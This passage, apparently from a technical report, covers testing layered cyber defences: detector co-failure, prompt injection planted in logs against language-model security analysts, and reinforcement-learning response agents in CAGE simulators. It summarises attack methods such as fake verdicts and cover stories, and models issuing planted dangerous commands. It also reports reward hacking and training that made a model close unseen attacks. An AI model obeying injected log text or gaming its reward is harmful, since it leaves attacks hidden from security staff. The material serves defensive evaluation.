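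Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, found larger gains. They submitted 1,599 malware samples from 2008 to 32 antivirus engines, repeating the test daily for up to 30 days, and analysed the 26 best. No single engine caught every sample every day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did. They tested only each product's signature matching. The service they used also shared every sample with all the suppliers, which probably made the engines more alike over time.

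The testing firm NSS Labs tried 1,711 exploits on 37 network defence products from 24 suppliers, according to SecurityWeek's *Layered Security Approach Still Fails to Block Exploits*. NSS Labs reported that only 19 of 606 pairs of products detected every exploit. Frei (2013), the firm's research director, found that significantly more exploits got past several layers than predicted by models that assume uncorrelated failures. eWEEK reported that eight exploits got past all nine firewalls in one set of tests.

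*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is a more recent study of a setting closer to the freight company's analyst and response agent. It tested programs that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. One layer consisted of fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the shared misses were 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. Judges from different suppliers also tended to miss the same actions.

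This supports combining different kinds of defence, but Yang didn't establish that the rules and judges fail independently, and no attacker adapted to them. Low correlation also doesn't guarantee that a layer is useful. The rules missed 53% of one set of actions, which mostly involved cloud and infrastructure systems. Adding rules for such systems cut the rule layer's overall misses by a fifth, which would have looked like a clear improvement in a test of that layer alone. But the expanded layer caught no more of the actions that groups of three judges had let through.

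### A measurement procedure

The freight company could measure co-failure in four steps:

1. Run every defence on the same attacks and record the result for each attack.
2. Work out how much agreement to expect from chance and difficulty.
3. Attack the assembled system.
4. Count false alarms with everything running.

For the first step, the tester needs complete intrusions, with both the malicious attachment and the traffic that follows. If the file detector quarantines an attachment, the traffic from the rest of the attack never reaches the network detector. The tester should let every intrusion continue on an isolated network and record what each detector would have done. A run with the detectors off would confirm that the attacks work.

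The company also has to decide what counts as a miss. In Yang's study, five conclusions reversed depending on whether sending an action to a person for review counted as stopping it. The freight company's analyst can answer "unsure", which may count as a success at noon but as a miss at two in the morning. If nobody has measured how staff handle these cases, the assessor should report the results under both definitions.

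Joint misses are rare, so the test needs many attacks. Out of 1,000 intrusions, the file detector might miss 50. If the network detector also missed 25 of those, its estimated miss rate on them would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%. That interval corresponds to 0.7 to 1.3 undetected intrusions a year, assuming the same 40 attempts a year and a 5% miss rate for the file detector.

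The second step is to compare the measured joint miss rate with the rate that chance and differences in attack difficulty would produce. For detectors A and B in the earlier table, multiplying their average miss rates gives 2%, while multiplying their miss rates within each attack type and then averaging across types gives 5.2%. If the measured joint miss rate were 8%, differences between the two attack types would explain 3.2 of the 6 percentage points above 2%. The remaining 2.8 points could come from a shared blind spot or from differences in difficulty within each type.

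If the tester searches for a separate disguise against each detector, the baseline should come from repeating the search against one detector and measuring how often the same malicious programs evade it each time. Alotaibi and Ahmed's no-safeguard baseline wouldn't work, because nearly all malware succeeds when no detector is running. If two detectors miss the same programs about as often as one detector does across repeated searches, they are close to being the same defence. Three runs are a sensible minimum, because on Llama 2 Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs gave a baseline that no pair of safeguards exceeded, and the third overturned that result.

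In the third step, the tester repeats the adaptive test used for a single detector, but has the attacker target the whole system and counts an attempt as a success only if the intruder reaches the contracts. The tester should report the attack method and budget with the result, and preferably try a second method, since the best layer against one attacker may be much weaker against another.

False alarms need the same measurement. If the company adds a second file detector with the same false alarm rate of 0.1%, its 200,000 files a day will produce between 200 and 400 false alarms, depending on how many the two detectors share. Correlation helps here, because shared false alarms create less work than separate ones. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) identifies rising false alarm rates as a main problem with combining commercial intrusion detectors.

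The company could raise an alarm only when both detectors agree, but the system would then miss an attack whenever either detector did. With miss rates of 10% and 20% and a correlation of 0.5, both detectors miss 8% of attacks, so the system would miss 10% + 20% − 8% = 22%. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) measured this effect for groups of three antivirus engines. When one alarm was enough, 52% of the groups caught every malicious file, but fewer than 5% did when two engines had to agree. Their data contained no harmless files, so they couldn't measure how many false alarms requiring agreement would have prevented.

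Adding up each detector's false alarms would miss those that arise only when the detectors' findings are combined. An unusual backup job and an invoice that scores 0.4 might each be harmless and raise no concern alone, but the analyst could connect them and call the laptop malicious. To find such cases, the company should run the whole system through several weeks of ordinary work, including month-end backups, and count both the alerts and the machines that the response agent would have isolated.

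## Testing language-model analysts that read evidence written by attackers

The freight company's detectors reduce whatever they inspect to a score, but its language-model analyst reads text, some of which attackers write. A web server logs the address a visitor requested and the name of the visitor's browser, and a failed login records the username someone typed. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that delivering this text takes no extra effort, because one request can carry both the attack and a message to the model that later reads the log.

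Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input so that the model does something its operator didn't want. The text may be an order to ignore earlier instructions, or a false explanation that makes an attack look routine. Orders can work because the model receives its instructions and the material it is examining in the same stream of text. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains that a model may follow commands from an untrusted source if the two aren't reliably separated.

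Released products have had this weakness. The security firm Tenable showed that an outsider could plant instructions in a log entry that Google's Gemini Cloud Assist would later summarise. Google had fixed the flaw by the time SiliconANGLE (2025) reported it. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) describes a flaw in the AI assistant OpenClaw that let outsiders write nearly 15 KB of text into its logs. Malware authors have also planted instructions for language models, in a 2025 sample known as Skynet, but the attempt failed, according to *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

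An assessor can find which text reaches the analyst by sending harmless marker strings through every public form and address, then searching the logs for them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues did this for three test applications in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. Every 100 requests left between about 6 and 75 log records containing the sender's text, depending on the application. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* goes further by testing which fields get through a real company's log system and can still influence the agents that read them.

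### Wrong labels, wrong summaries and harmful actions

Injected text can make the analyst misclassify an event, for example by labelling the night-time copying from the contracts server "benign". It can make the analyst leave the attack out of its summary or play it down, even if the label is right. It can also lead the analyst to take a harmful action, such as isolating a healthy server or weakening a security setting. A test should score labels, summaries and actions separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

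*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four language models the power to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts during simulated intrusions. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of each model's 40 episodes. A test of classification alone would have missed these wrong actions. Every scenario contained injected text, so the experiment can't show how many of them the text caused.

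### Three tasks under the same attack

Pandey and Bhujang asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. They generated 200 entries for each combination of task, defence and attack, and added text to the 120 malicious ones. The text was a direct order, a false claim of authority, a fake official verdict in the log's own format, or an order disguised as encoded data.

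They compared four settings. In the table, the first figure is the average success rate across the four kinds of text, and the second is the rate for the most successful kind.

| Setting | Classification | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21% / 68% | 38% / 96% | 21% / 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 8% / 17% | 31% / 75% | 13% / 37% |
| Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | 11% / 22% | 19% / 35% | 9% / 21% |
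| Marked, with only a few fixed answers allowed | 12% / 33% | 16% / 38% | 8% / 20% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable in every setting, partly because a summary counted as a success for the attacker if it merely omitted or softened the attack. These failures are still serious for anyone who relies on the summary, and they are hard to spot. With no defence, the imitation formatting spoiled 96% of summaries without producing any explicit "benign" labels, so a monitor that checked only for such labels would have missed them all.

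Pandey and Bhujang report that defences cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But an attacker has no reason to use an average method, and the best text still worked 20% to 38% of the time with fixed answers. Removing suspicious phrases did about as well by that measure. Most of these rates have margins of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

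The text that imitated encoded data did not succeed on any task, which suggests that the model rarely missed these attacks when there was no injection. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of injection well, but the entries were synthetic and probably easier to judge than real ones. The model was also given the entries directly and did not have to find them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a harder kind of test, in which the system receives one alert and has to search the recorded logs for the evidence itself.

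### Commands planted in cloud logs

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested for harmful actions. The benchmark has 42 cases, of which 32 contain a planted command and 10 are harmless. Eight models investigated problems in cloud systems using tools that accepted any command but didn't carry it out. Each model met each case five times under three sets of instructions. One allowed it to investigate and fix problems, another told it to report without fixing anything, and the last told it to apply fixes directly. These are the results when the models were allowed to fix problems:

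| Model | Issued the planted command (95% confidence interval) | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command in a harmless case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 57.5% | 4% |
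| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) | 19.4% | 0% |

The results vary so widely that one model's result is almost useless for predicting another's. The last two columns matter as much as the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19% of trials, compared with none in the harmless cases. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as likely to issue a dangerous command without an attacker as with one. Noticing an attack wasn't enough to prevent harm. Sonnet flagged the injection in 115 of 160 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a command and issued the rest.

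The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 160 trials as independent when the trials are five repetitions of 32 cases. GPT-4o resisted one case all five times and was misled by another all five times. If repetitions of a case always gave the same result, there would be only 32 independent results, and the interval for Sonnet's 0% would extend to about 11% instead of 2.3%.

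Telling models to report without fixing anything had a large effect. Seven models then issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, although Llama still did so in 30%. Telling models to apply fixes directly had no consistent effect in the six cases where the planted command would have run the attacker's own code. The attacker's successes rose from 22 to 28 out of 30 against GPT-4o but fell from 29 to 19 against Llama.

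### Orders, cover stories and newer models

The models in these experiments are ageing. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the strongest models in *LogJack* had successors by late 2026. Older results can overstate or understate the risk. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification with no defence, but the actual rate was zero.

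Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran a more recent test in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Two models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, decided which alerts to close and which to pass to security staff. Adding fixed instructions to the logs caused flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then used another model as an adaptive attacker, which wrote cover stories in fields that an intruder would control, received only the verdict and tried again. Against flash-lite, 22% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, 17% succeeded at the first attempt and no others succeeded within four. These percentages exclude attacks that the models had closed without any injected text (19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4).

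Other experiments also find that a false story can change a model's verdict when a direct order does not. Choi and colleagues added a false product description to malicious files, presenting each file as part of a security program. Of the 35 files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally called malicious, it then called 30 benign, while direct orders changed none of its verdicts to benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the 35 benign, but rated 71% and 43% of them, respectively, as something less than malicious. These two models might have rated some of those files as only suspicious even without the description, because the comparison used Gemini's original verdicts. When their verdicts stayed the same, their stated confidence fell, which could lower an alert's priority for review.

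Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that diagnose and repair faults. Their attack caused errors and left a plausible but false explanation in the logs, along with a harmful "repair". Agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the repair in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard kinds of injected instruction never worked, even against the most vulnerable combination of agent and application.

Fixed text can be harmful. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report an average attack success rate of 83.4% across three production models. Successes included false alarms and leaked information as well as concealed attacks, so the figure is not a rate of missed intrusions.

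A company can't assume that its own analyst is as resistant as the best current model. Small models are attractive for work of this volume, and Canale paid roughly a tenth as much per alert for flash-lite as for Gemini 4. Further training can also make an analyst worse. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If the chance of an attack is p, closing the alert earns more on average when

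(1 − p) − p > 0.5p,

that is, whenever p is below 0.4. In all six training runs on a restricted set of attack types, the model became more likely to close alerts about types it had not seen. It closed 43% to 86% of them, up from 36% before this training. Canale suspects the reward but couldn't confirm it. The freight company should therefore ask which attacks its supplier left out of training, and test on those.

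### From one summary to the whole system

Suppose the intruder on the clerk's laptop names files and programs so that the log looks like an approved test of the backups. The analyst writes in its summary that the IT department copied the contracts as part of that test, and bases its verdict of "benign" on that summary. The response agent leaves the laptop connected, and security staff see only a closed alert with a plausible explanation. The next retraining then treats the invoice and the copying as harmless.

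A misleading summary does harm even when its verdict is right. If the analyst writes "malicious" but leaves out the contracts server, the agent still isolates the laptop and the training labels are correct, but nobody learns that the contracts were stolen, so nobody warns the customers.

The number of intrusions the system misses depends on its detectors as well as the analyst's error rate. According to the suppliers' figures, two malicious attachments a year get past the file detector, and the network detector flags 1.6 of the resulting intrusions for the analyst. The other 0.4 go undetected. If the analyst wrongly closes 10% of the flagged intrusions, the undetected total rises to 0.56 a year. If cover stories push its error rate to 50%, the total rises to 1.2.

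The chance of missing an intrusion also depends on how many alerts it raises and whether the analyst's errors are independent. Suppose an intrusion raises three alerts and the analyst has a 30% chance of wrongly closing each one. It will close all three in only 2.7% of intrusions if the errors are independent, but in 30% if they all depend on whether it believes the same cover story.

Canale measured how many alerts the model closed and how many detected attacks lost all their alerts as a result. In one design, every alert went to the model. With no attacker trying to mislead it, Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack, which left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert.

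In another design, a fixed policy sent the most serious alerts directly to security staff. Gemini 4 could close the rest only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The detectors also linked evidence across accounts and machines, so one attack usually raised several alerts. Only 25 of 127 detected attacks now depended on the model's verdict. The model closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but every attack still had another alert open, so counting closed alerts alone would have overstated the danger.

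The result was weaker when Canale repeated the test on three new simulated periods, where the model erased four of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The adaptive attacker erased none of the seven attacks it tried to hide from the complete system, but with so few attempts its true success rate could be as high as 41%. The simulation also gave the system complete logs and reliable records of who owned each machine, which few companies have.

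### What the defences achieve and cost

The easiest defence is to tell the model which text is data and instruct it not to trust that text. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, marking the log fields lowered the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. When Choi and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to treat claims inside a file as unverified, it classified 15 of 35 malicious files as benign, down from 29. They recommend having ordinary software check what it can, such as a file's digital signature, and report the result to the model separately from the claims in the file.

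Commercial filters for injected text did poorly on logs. Shah tested three that could inspect the planted commands, and each flagged at most one of the 32, although they caught the same text outside a log. Pasquini and colleagues found that two filters missed all of the team's false explanations and a third caught 15%. Combining defences helped more. Karanjai and colleagues cut successful attacks by 90.4% with filtering, firmer instructions and output checks, though about 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

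Removing the attacker's text worked much better. Pasquini and colleagues replaced every field that an outsider could write with a neutral placeholder, and none of their attacks succeeded. Without an attack, the agent completed 17 of 36 repair tasks, compared with 18 when it could read everything. Removing this text would probably impair a security analyst more, because the attacker's text is often the evidence. With placeholders, the freight company's analyst could still see that a laptop copied three gigabytes at two in the morning, but not which command did it. The company could have the analyst judge each case with and without placeholders and send it to a person if the two verdicts differ, but this would double the number of model calls.

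Restricting the output to fixed answers prevents misleading prose, but the model still chooses an answer after reading the attacker's text, and staff lose the explanation. Restricting permissions is more dependable because an analyst with no tool for running commands can't run any, even if an instruction not to run them fails, as it did with Llama. Canale's policy likewise limits what the model may close. The system that used it kept 61% of all attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, while one that gave Gemini 4 more freedom kept 43% with 3.1. The policy's confidence requirement didn't help with the small models that Canale trained, because they stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. Only the rule based on the detectors' risk scores gave any protection.

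Human approval takes time. In Canale's simulation, automatic responses contained 17 attacks, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and six reviews a day. Having a person review every alert contained 32, but raised the median delay to 28.7 minutes and the number of reviews to 76 a day. The reviewer may also be reading the attacker's false explanation. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often made this explanation more convincing by adding true details about the system, such as the exact version of a program. An approval test should therefore include summaries that an attacker has already corrupted, and compare reviewers who see only the summary with reviewers who also see the original log entries. The freight company's duty manager, who decides by phone at night, may hear only the summary.

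## Testing agents that choose the response

The freight company's detectors and analyst only produce scores and text, but its response agent switches machines off. A fixed set of examples with right answers can't test such an agent, because each action changes what happens next. If the agent isolates the clerk's laptop, the intruder may move to another machine, and the agent must then respond to that move. Researchers therefore run such agents through whole simulated attacks and add up the damage.

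### The decision problem

The agent repeats the same cycle, perhaps once a minute:

1. It receives an observation, which for the freight company is the analyst's verdict and the table of machine states.
2. It chooses an action, such as isolating or restoring a machine.
3. The intruder and the staff carry on with what they are doing, and the network changes.
4. In training, the simulator gives the agent a reward, usually a penalty for any harm in that step.

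The observation is partial. The agent never sees a list of the machines an intruder controls, so it has to infer this from alerts that may be late, wrong or missing. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process:

(S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ).

S, A and γ are the states, actions and discount factor, as in the game between attacker and defender described earlier, and R is the set of possible rewards. P gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each one. At time t the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

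Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The reward has to penalise disruption as well as intrusion, or the agent could score well by keeping everything switched off. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for each hour that an intruder controls the contracts server and 4 points for each hour that the server is offline. If the probability of an intruder is p, leaving the server running for the next hour carries an average penalty of 10p points, and isolating it carries a penalty of 4. The agent should isolate the server when p is above 0.4. If the penalty for downtime were only 1 point, the agent should isolate the server when p is above 0.1, and staff would lose access much more often because of harmless anomalies. These penalties determine how readily the company shuts down its own machines, though an engineer may have chosen them to make training work.

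### The CAGE challenges

Much of the evidence on learned response comes from the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests run on a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the organisers write the attackers for each scenario and entrants train a defender to beat them.

The first two contests used a small company network. The CAGE 2 network has 13 machines in three zones, and the attacker has to cross all three to reach an operational server. One scripted attacker, B-line, is programmed with the shortest route. Another, Meander, explores each zone before moving to the next. A third does nothing. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that the defender isn't told which attacker it faces. Each defender plays games of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and its score is the sum of its rewards, with zero the best possible.

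*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning entry that averaged −8.09 against B-line over 100 steps. An agent loses 10 points for each step in which the operational server is compromised, so the paper concludes that on average the server is never compromised. But an agent that lost the server for 16 steps in one game out of 20 and played nearly perfectly in the rest would have almost the same average (0.05 × 160 = 8), and that one game would matter a great deal to a company.

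CAGE 4 is larger. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues designed it to test teams of learning agents on an enterprise network, as they describe in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025). Five defenders each protect part of a network whose size varies from game to game. Simulated staff use the machines. The team loses points whenever they can't work, including when a defender is restoring their machine, according to the official documentation, *CAGE Challenge 4*. The staff also set off false alerts and sometimes let an attacker in by falling for phishing. The standard attacker follows a table of probabilities. For example, once it has ordinary access to a machine, it is equally likely to try for full control or to look for other machines first.

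Later studies mostly use two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, as baselines because these are the two with published code and trained models. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the contest, and none of the four teams above it released code or trained models. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues developed H-MARL, in which one policy chooses the kind of task and others carry it out. Their paper, *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber* (2024), also reports the share of machines that stay clean and the number of needless recoveries, which are easier to relate to a real network than a score.

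### When the attacker or the network changes

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, ran both defenders against the standard attacker and against one they wrote by hand, called Wrecker. Wrecker has the same actions, but it takes control of machines faster, spends more of its time doing damage and prefers to return to machines it already controls. KEEP's average score over 100 games fell from −187.32 to −1115.65, and H-MARL's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. Both lost about six times as many points as before. Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against attackers between the two:

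| Attacker | KEEP's average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187 |
| Wrecker's faster and more damaging behaviour, random choice of machine | −317 |
| The same, with 16% of the choice weighted towards machines it already controls | −539 |
| The same, with 32% | −773 |
| The same, with 64% (Wrecker) | −1,116 |

Most of the decline therefore appeared when the attacker began returning to its earlier victims, an ordinary tactic. Some decline was unavoidable, because Wrecker does more damage with each machine. But Rice and colleagues also tested a simple rule that was given the exact set of machines the attacker controlled, and their figures imply that it scored about −275 against Wrecker. Better information or better choices could have prevented most of KEEP's loss, although no real defender has perfect information.

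Not every new attacker made KEEP perform worse. Against eight others from a published toolkit, it scored between −99 and −206. Wrecker hasn't been shown to be the worst case, because nobody searched for its most damaging settings or trained an attacker as a best response to KEEP.

A learned defender can also fail against an attacker that is slower than the ones it trained on. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested Cardiff, a winning agent from CAGE 2. Cardiff has one policy for the B-line attacker and another for Meander, and a hand-written rule chooses between them. King and colleagues gave the attackers a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn. In the worst case, Cardiff's score became 1,982% worse, which would turn a score of −10 into about −208. Against the slower Meander, Cardiff's rule chose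 the policy for B-line.

King and colleagues' own agent, which treats the network as a graph of connected machines, did about as well as before or better against slow attackers in CAGE 2. KEEP, which they built with the same method, evidently still wasn't prepared for Wrecker in CAGE 4. One successful test against a changed attacker is therefore weak evidence that a method will cope with the next change.

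Small changes to the network can matter as much. One version of the graph-based agent relied on the machines being in a fixed order. When the researchers shuffled the order and changed nothing else, its average score fell to −1,950.72, about as bad as choosing actions at random. Two versions that didn't rely on the order changed in score by less than 2%, but both had difficulty after the researchers added eight user machines. The freight company could run the same checks by renumbering its simulated laptops, then adding and removing some.

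### What a score can hide

Rice and colleagues set out mainly to audit CAGE 4 scores. They found that the simulator discards any action requested while an agent is busy with its previous one. It gives no error, and the observation described in the documentation doesn't show whether the agent is busy. If the discarded action is a Restore, the simulator still deducts a point.

KEEP and H-MARL both check whether they are busy before acting. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, entirely because of penalties for Restores that never happened. H-MARL carried out the same actions as it did with the check on in all 100 games, so the network was no less secure. KEEP lost 99.58 points in the same test, almost entirely because of these penalties.

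Each restore that does happen also loses the agent a point, on top of the penalty for staff who can't work in the meantime. The documentation's reward tables omit this deduction, but it makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between KEEP and H-MARL. Most of the gap therefore reflects how often each one restores machines, though someone comparing the two scores might think that H-MARL keeps attackers out much better.

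Scores also depend heavily on chance. KEEP gives each possible action a probability and draws one at random, and a different draw can change the rest of the game. To measure this, Rice and colleagues replayed the same 100 starting situations with different random draws. The draws and their consequences accounted for 88.9% of the variance in game outcomes, with a 95% interval of 71.6% to 99.8%. Two runs of the same policy differed by as much as 14.9 points on average, while 4.65 points separated first and second place in the contest. The official evaluation doesn't fix the random draws, so nobody can reproduce a published score exactly.

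A company might prefer an agent that always takes its most probable action, because it would be easier to predict. KEEP scored −552.22 when it ran that way, almost three times its usual loss, so the test has to use the same action-selection setting as the deployed agent.

Nor does a result for one trained model carry over to another trained by the same method. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and ran it three times from scratch, and the average scores ranged from −316.72 to −189.97. They recommend publishing five things with any score:

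1. **Artifact:** which trained model and version of the code produced it, and whether the model is the released one or a retrained copy.
2. **Sampling and spread:** how the policy picks its actions, the random seeds, the number of games, and what the reported spread measures.
3. **Criterion and scenario:** what the researchers scored, by what rule and on which scenario.
4. **Adversary:** which attacker the defender faced.
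5. **Counting:** whether the counts show actions requested or actions carried out, with both figures for Restores.

None of the five published sets of comparisons examined covered even the first four items. The audit applies to one simulator and two defenders, so the faults may not exist elsewhere. The freight company could still ask its supplier for the same five items.

### Choosing the reward

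CAGE uses a dense reward, which combines many penalties for different states and actions. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared dense rewards with sparse ones, which add or subtract a point only in one or two situations. They used an abstract simulator called Yawning Titan and a faster version of CAGE 2. For each setting, they trained 25 agents and tested each agent in 1,000 games.

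To compare agents with different rewards, they needed a measure that didn't depend on the reward. Most simulators count compromised machines at the end of a step, so they miss a machine that the attacker takes and the defender recovers within the same step. Bates and colleagues counted both partway through and at the end, and used

score = max(machines compromised partway, machines compromised at the end).

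These are the averages per step. The exact conditions for a reward differed slightly between the simulators.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | CAGE 2 | CAGE 2, worst 5% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain a point if the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Gain a point if clean, lose one for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Lose a point only for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
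| Standard dense reward | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Rewarding a clean network worked much better in Yawning Titan. A reward that only punished disaster worked badly, because an agent encounters fewer disasters as it improves and has less to learn from. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce more effective agents with less risk. Their CAGE 2 results only partly support this, because the average improved slightly but the worst 5% were worse than with the standard reward.

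The reward also affected which parts of the network the agents protected. Agents rewarded for a clean network let the attacker take full control of enterprise machines 1.31 times per game, compared with 21.80 under the standard reward. They also restored machines less often, even though restoring carried no penalty. But the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per game, up from 0.03 under the standard reward. Bates and colleagues consider the clean-network agents' behaviour closer to what defenders want. The freight company loses £50,000 whenever its dispatch system stops, so it might reasonably prefer agents trained with the standard reward.

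Most simulators also make the attacker and defender take turns in a fixed order. With a random order, the attacker sometimes moves twice before the defender can respond. In Yawning Titan, switching to a random order raised the average number of compromised machines from 0.90 to 4.50 for agents trained with the best sparse reward, and from 5.65 to 13.24 for those trained with the standard reward. Bates and colleagues recommend testing with a random order by default, starting with a sparse reward that matches the real goal, measuring compromise directly, and reporting how much results vary between training runs and how bad the worst 5% are.

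### When the defence causes the outage

As in the earlier STPA-Sec example, an intruder on one laptop might trick the response agent into isolating a healthy server by making odd connections to it. If that server runs the dispatch system, the lorries stop. Suppose that an intruder is on the dispatch server on 1% of nights. Odd connections appear on half of those nights, and on 0.5% of the others. When they appear, the chance of an intruder is

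(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.50.

With the penalties used earlier, isolation is the right choice because 0.50 is above 0.4. But intruders elsewhere on the network could start making the same connections on purpose. The connections would then no longer be good evidence that the server is compromised, but an agent not trained on this trick would keep isolating it. If five intruders a year try this and 30% succeed, the company loses an expected £75,000 a year, on top of the cost of any stoppages the agent causes by itself.

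The evidence that this could work is indirect. KEEP restores many healthy machines even when nobody is trying to make it do so. In Rice and colleagues' tests, it carried out about 77 Restores per game, and the attacker controlled the machine in only 45.6% of them. The other 42 or so were needless, and each took five steps of a 500-step game. A different measure can hide this problem. If a Restore counts as correct whenever the machine has had an alert since its last recovery, 71.6% of KEEP's Restores are correct.

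Some researchers have prepared for attackers who do this on purpose. Hicks and colleagues note that an early training environment, FARLAND, included attackers that manipulate what the defender observes. But the CAGE studies don't measure how often an attacker can deliberately trigger an outage, because their scripted attackers don't try to. The freight company would need a tester who tries to cause downtime by getting the agent to isolate a healthy machine that the business needs. It should compare the hours lost in that test with the hours lost when the same attacker faces no agent and when the agent runs with no attacker.

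The limiting program described earlier would block this attack, but it would leave a real intruder on the dispatch system until a person acted. The results of these tests help determine how much authority the agent should have to act without approval.

### Language-model response agents

A language model can choose responses without training in a simulator and can give reasons for them. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested this in CAGE 4. A team of five agents using GPT-4o-mini had an average score of −2547 across several attackers, compared with −493 for a team trained by reinforcement learning. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the language models did worse than no defender. They also took about 100 times as long to run and sometimes misread messages, for example by attributing one to the wrong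 teammate.

These results probably understate what language models can do. Castro and colleagues ran only two games per setting, with small models that are now old. They didn't tell the models how the simulator would score them, and their description of Restore may have discouraged its use. They also left out the option of waiting. Rice and colleagues point out that the models therefore kept requesting actions while busy, and that the simulator would have discarded those requests. In a game with a different model, o3-mini, about a fifth of the decisions fell into a group where the agent noted that a decoy was still being set up but requested an analysis anyway. Some of the poor performance may therefore come from how the models were connected to the simulator.

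Testing the response agent alone also leaves out attacks on its inputs. In Barnes's simulated incidents, where an attacker had planted text in the evidence, language models often took a wrong action along with the right one. A fair comparison for the freight company would place both kinds of agent after its real analyst, with the same alerts and time limits.

### From a simulator to a real network

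Hicks and colleagues, whose guidance draws on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists, describe two ways a simulator can differ from a real network. The simulated machines, staff and attackers may behave unrealistically, or the agent's task may be unrealistic even when the simulation is realistic. For example, the agent may see information that no monitoring tool could provide, or restore a server instantly.

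They advise developers to start with a small version of the problem and check it against real software before making it larger. Simulated attackers should vary and adapt, and simulated staff should do enough ordinary work for the agent to be able to disrupt it, since otherwise the agent may learn to stop intruders by blocking everyone. They also warn against reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without defending the network well, and suggest recording which machines the attacker reaches and how the agent responds.

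Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, run by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, developed a series of increasingly realistic environments, from Yawning Titan, the simplest, to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues report that ARCD had some success in moving an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, but only after considerable engineering work.

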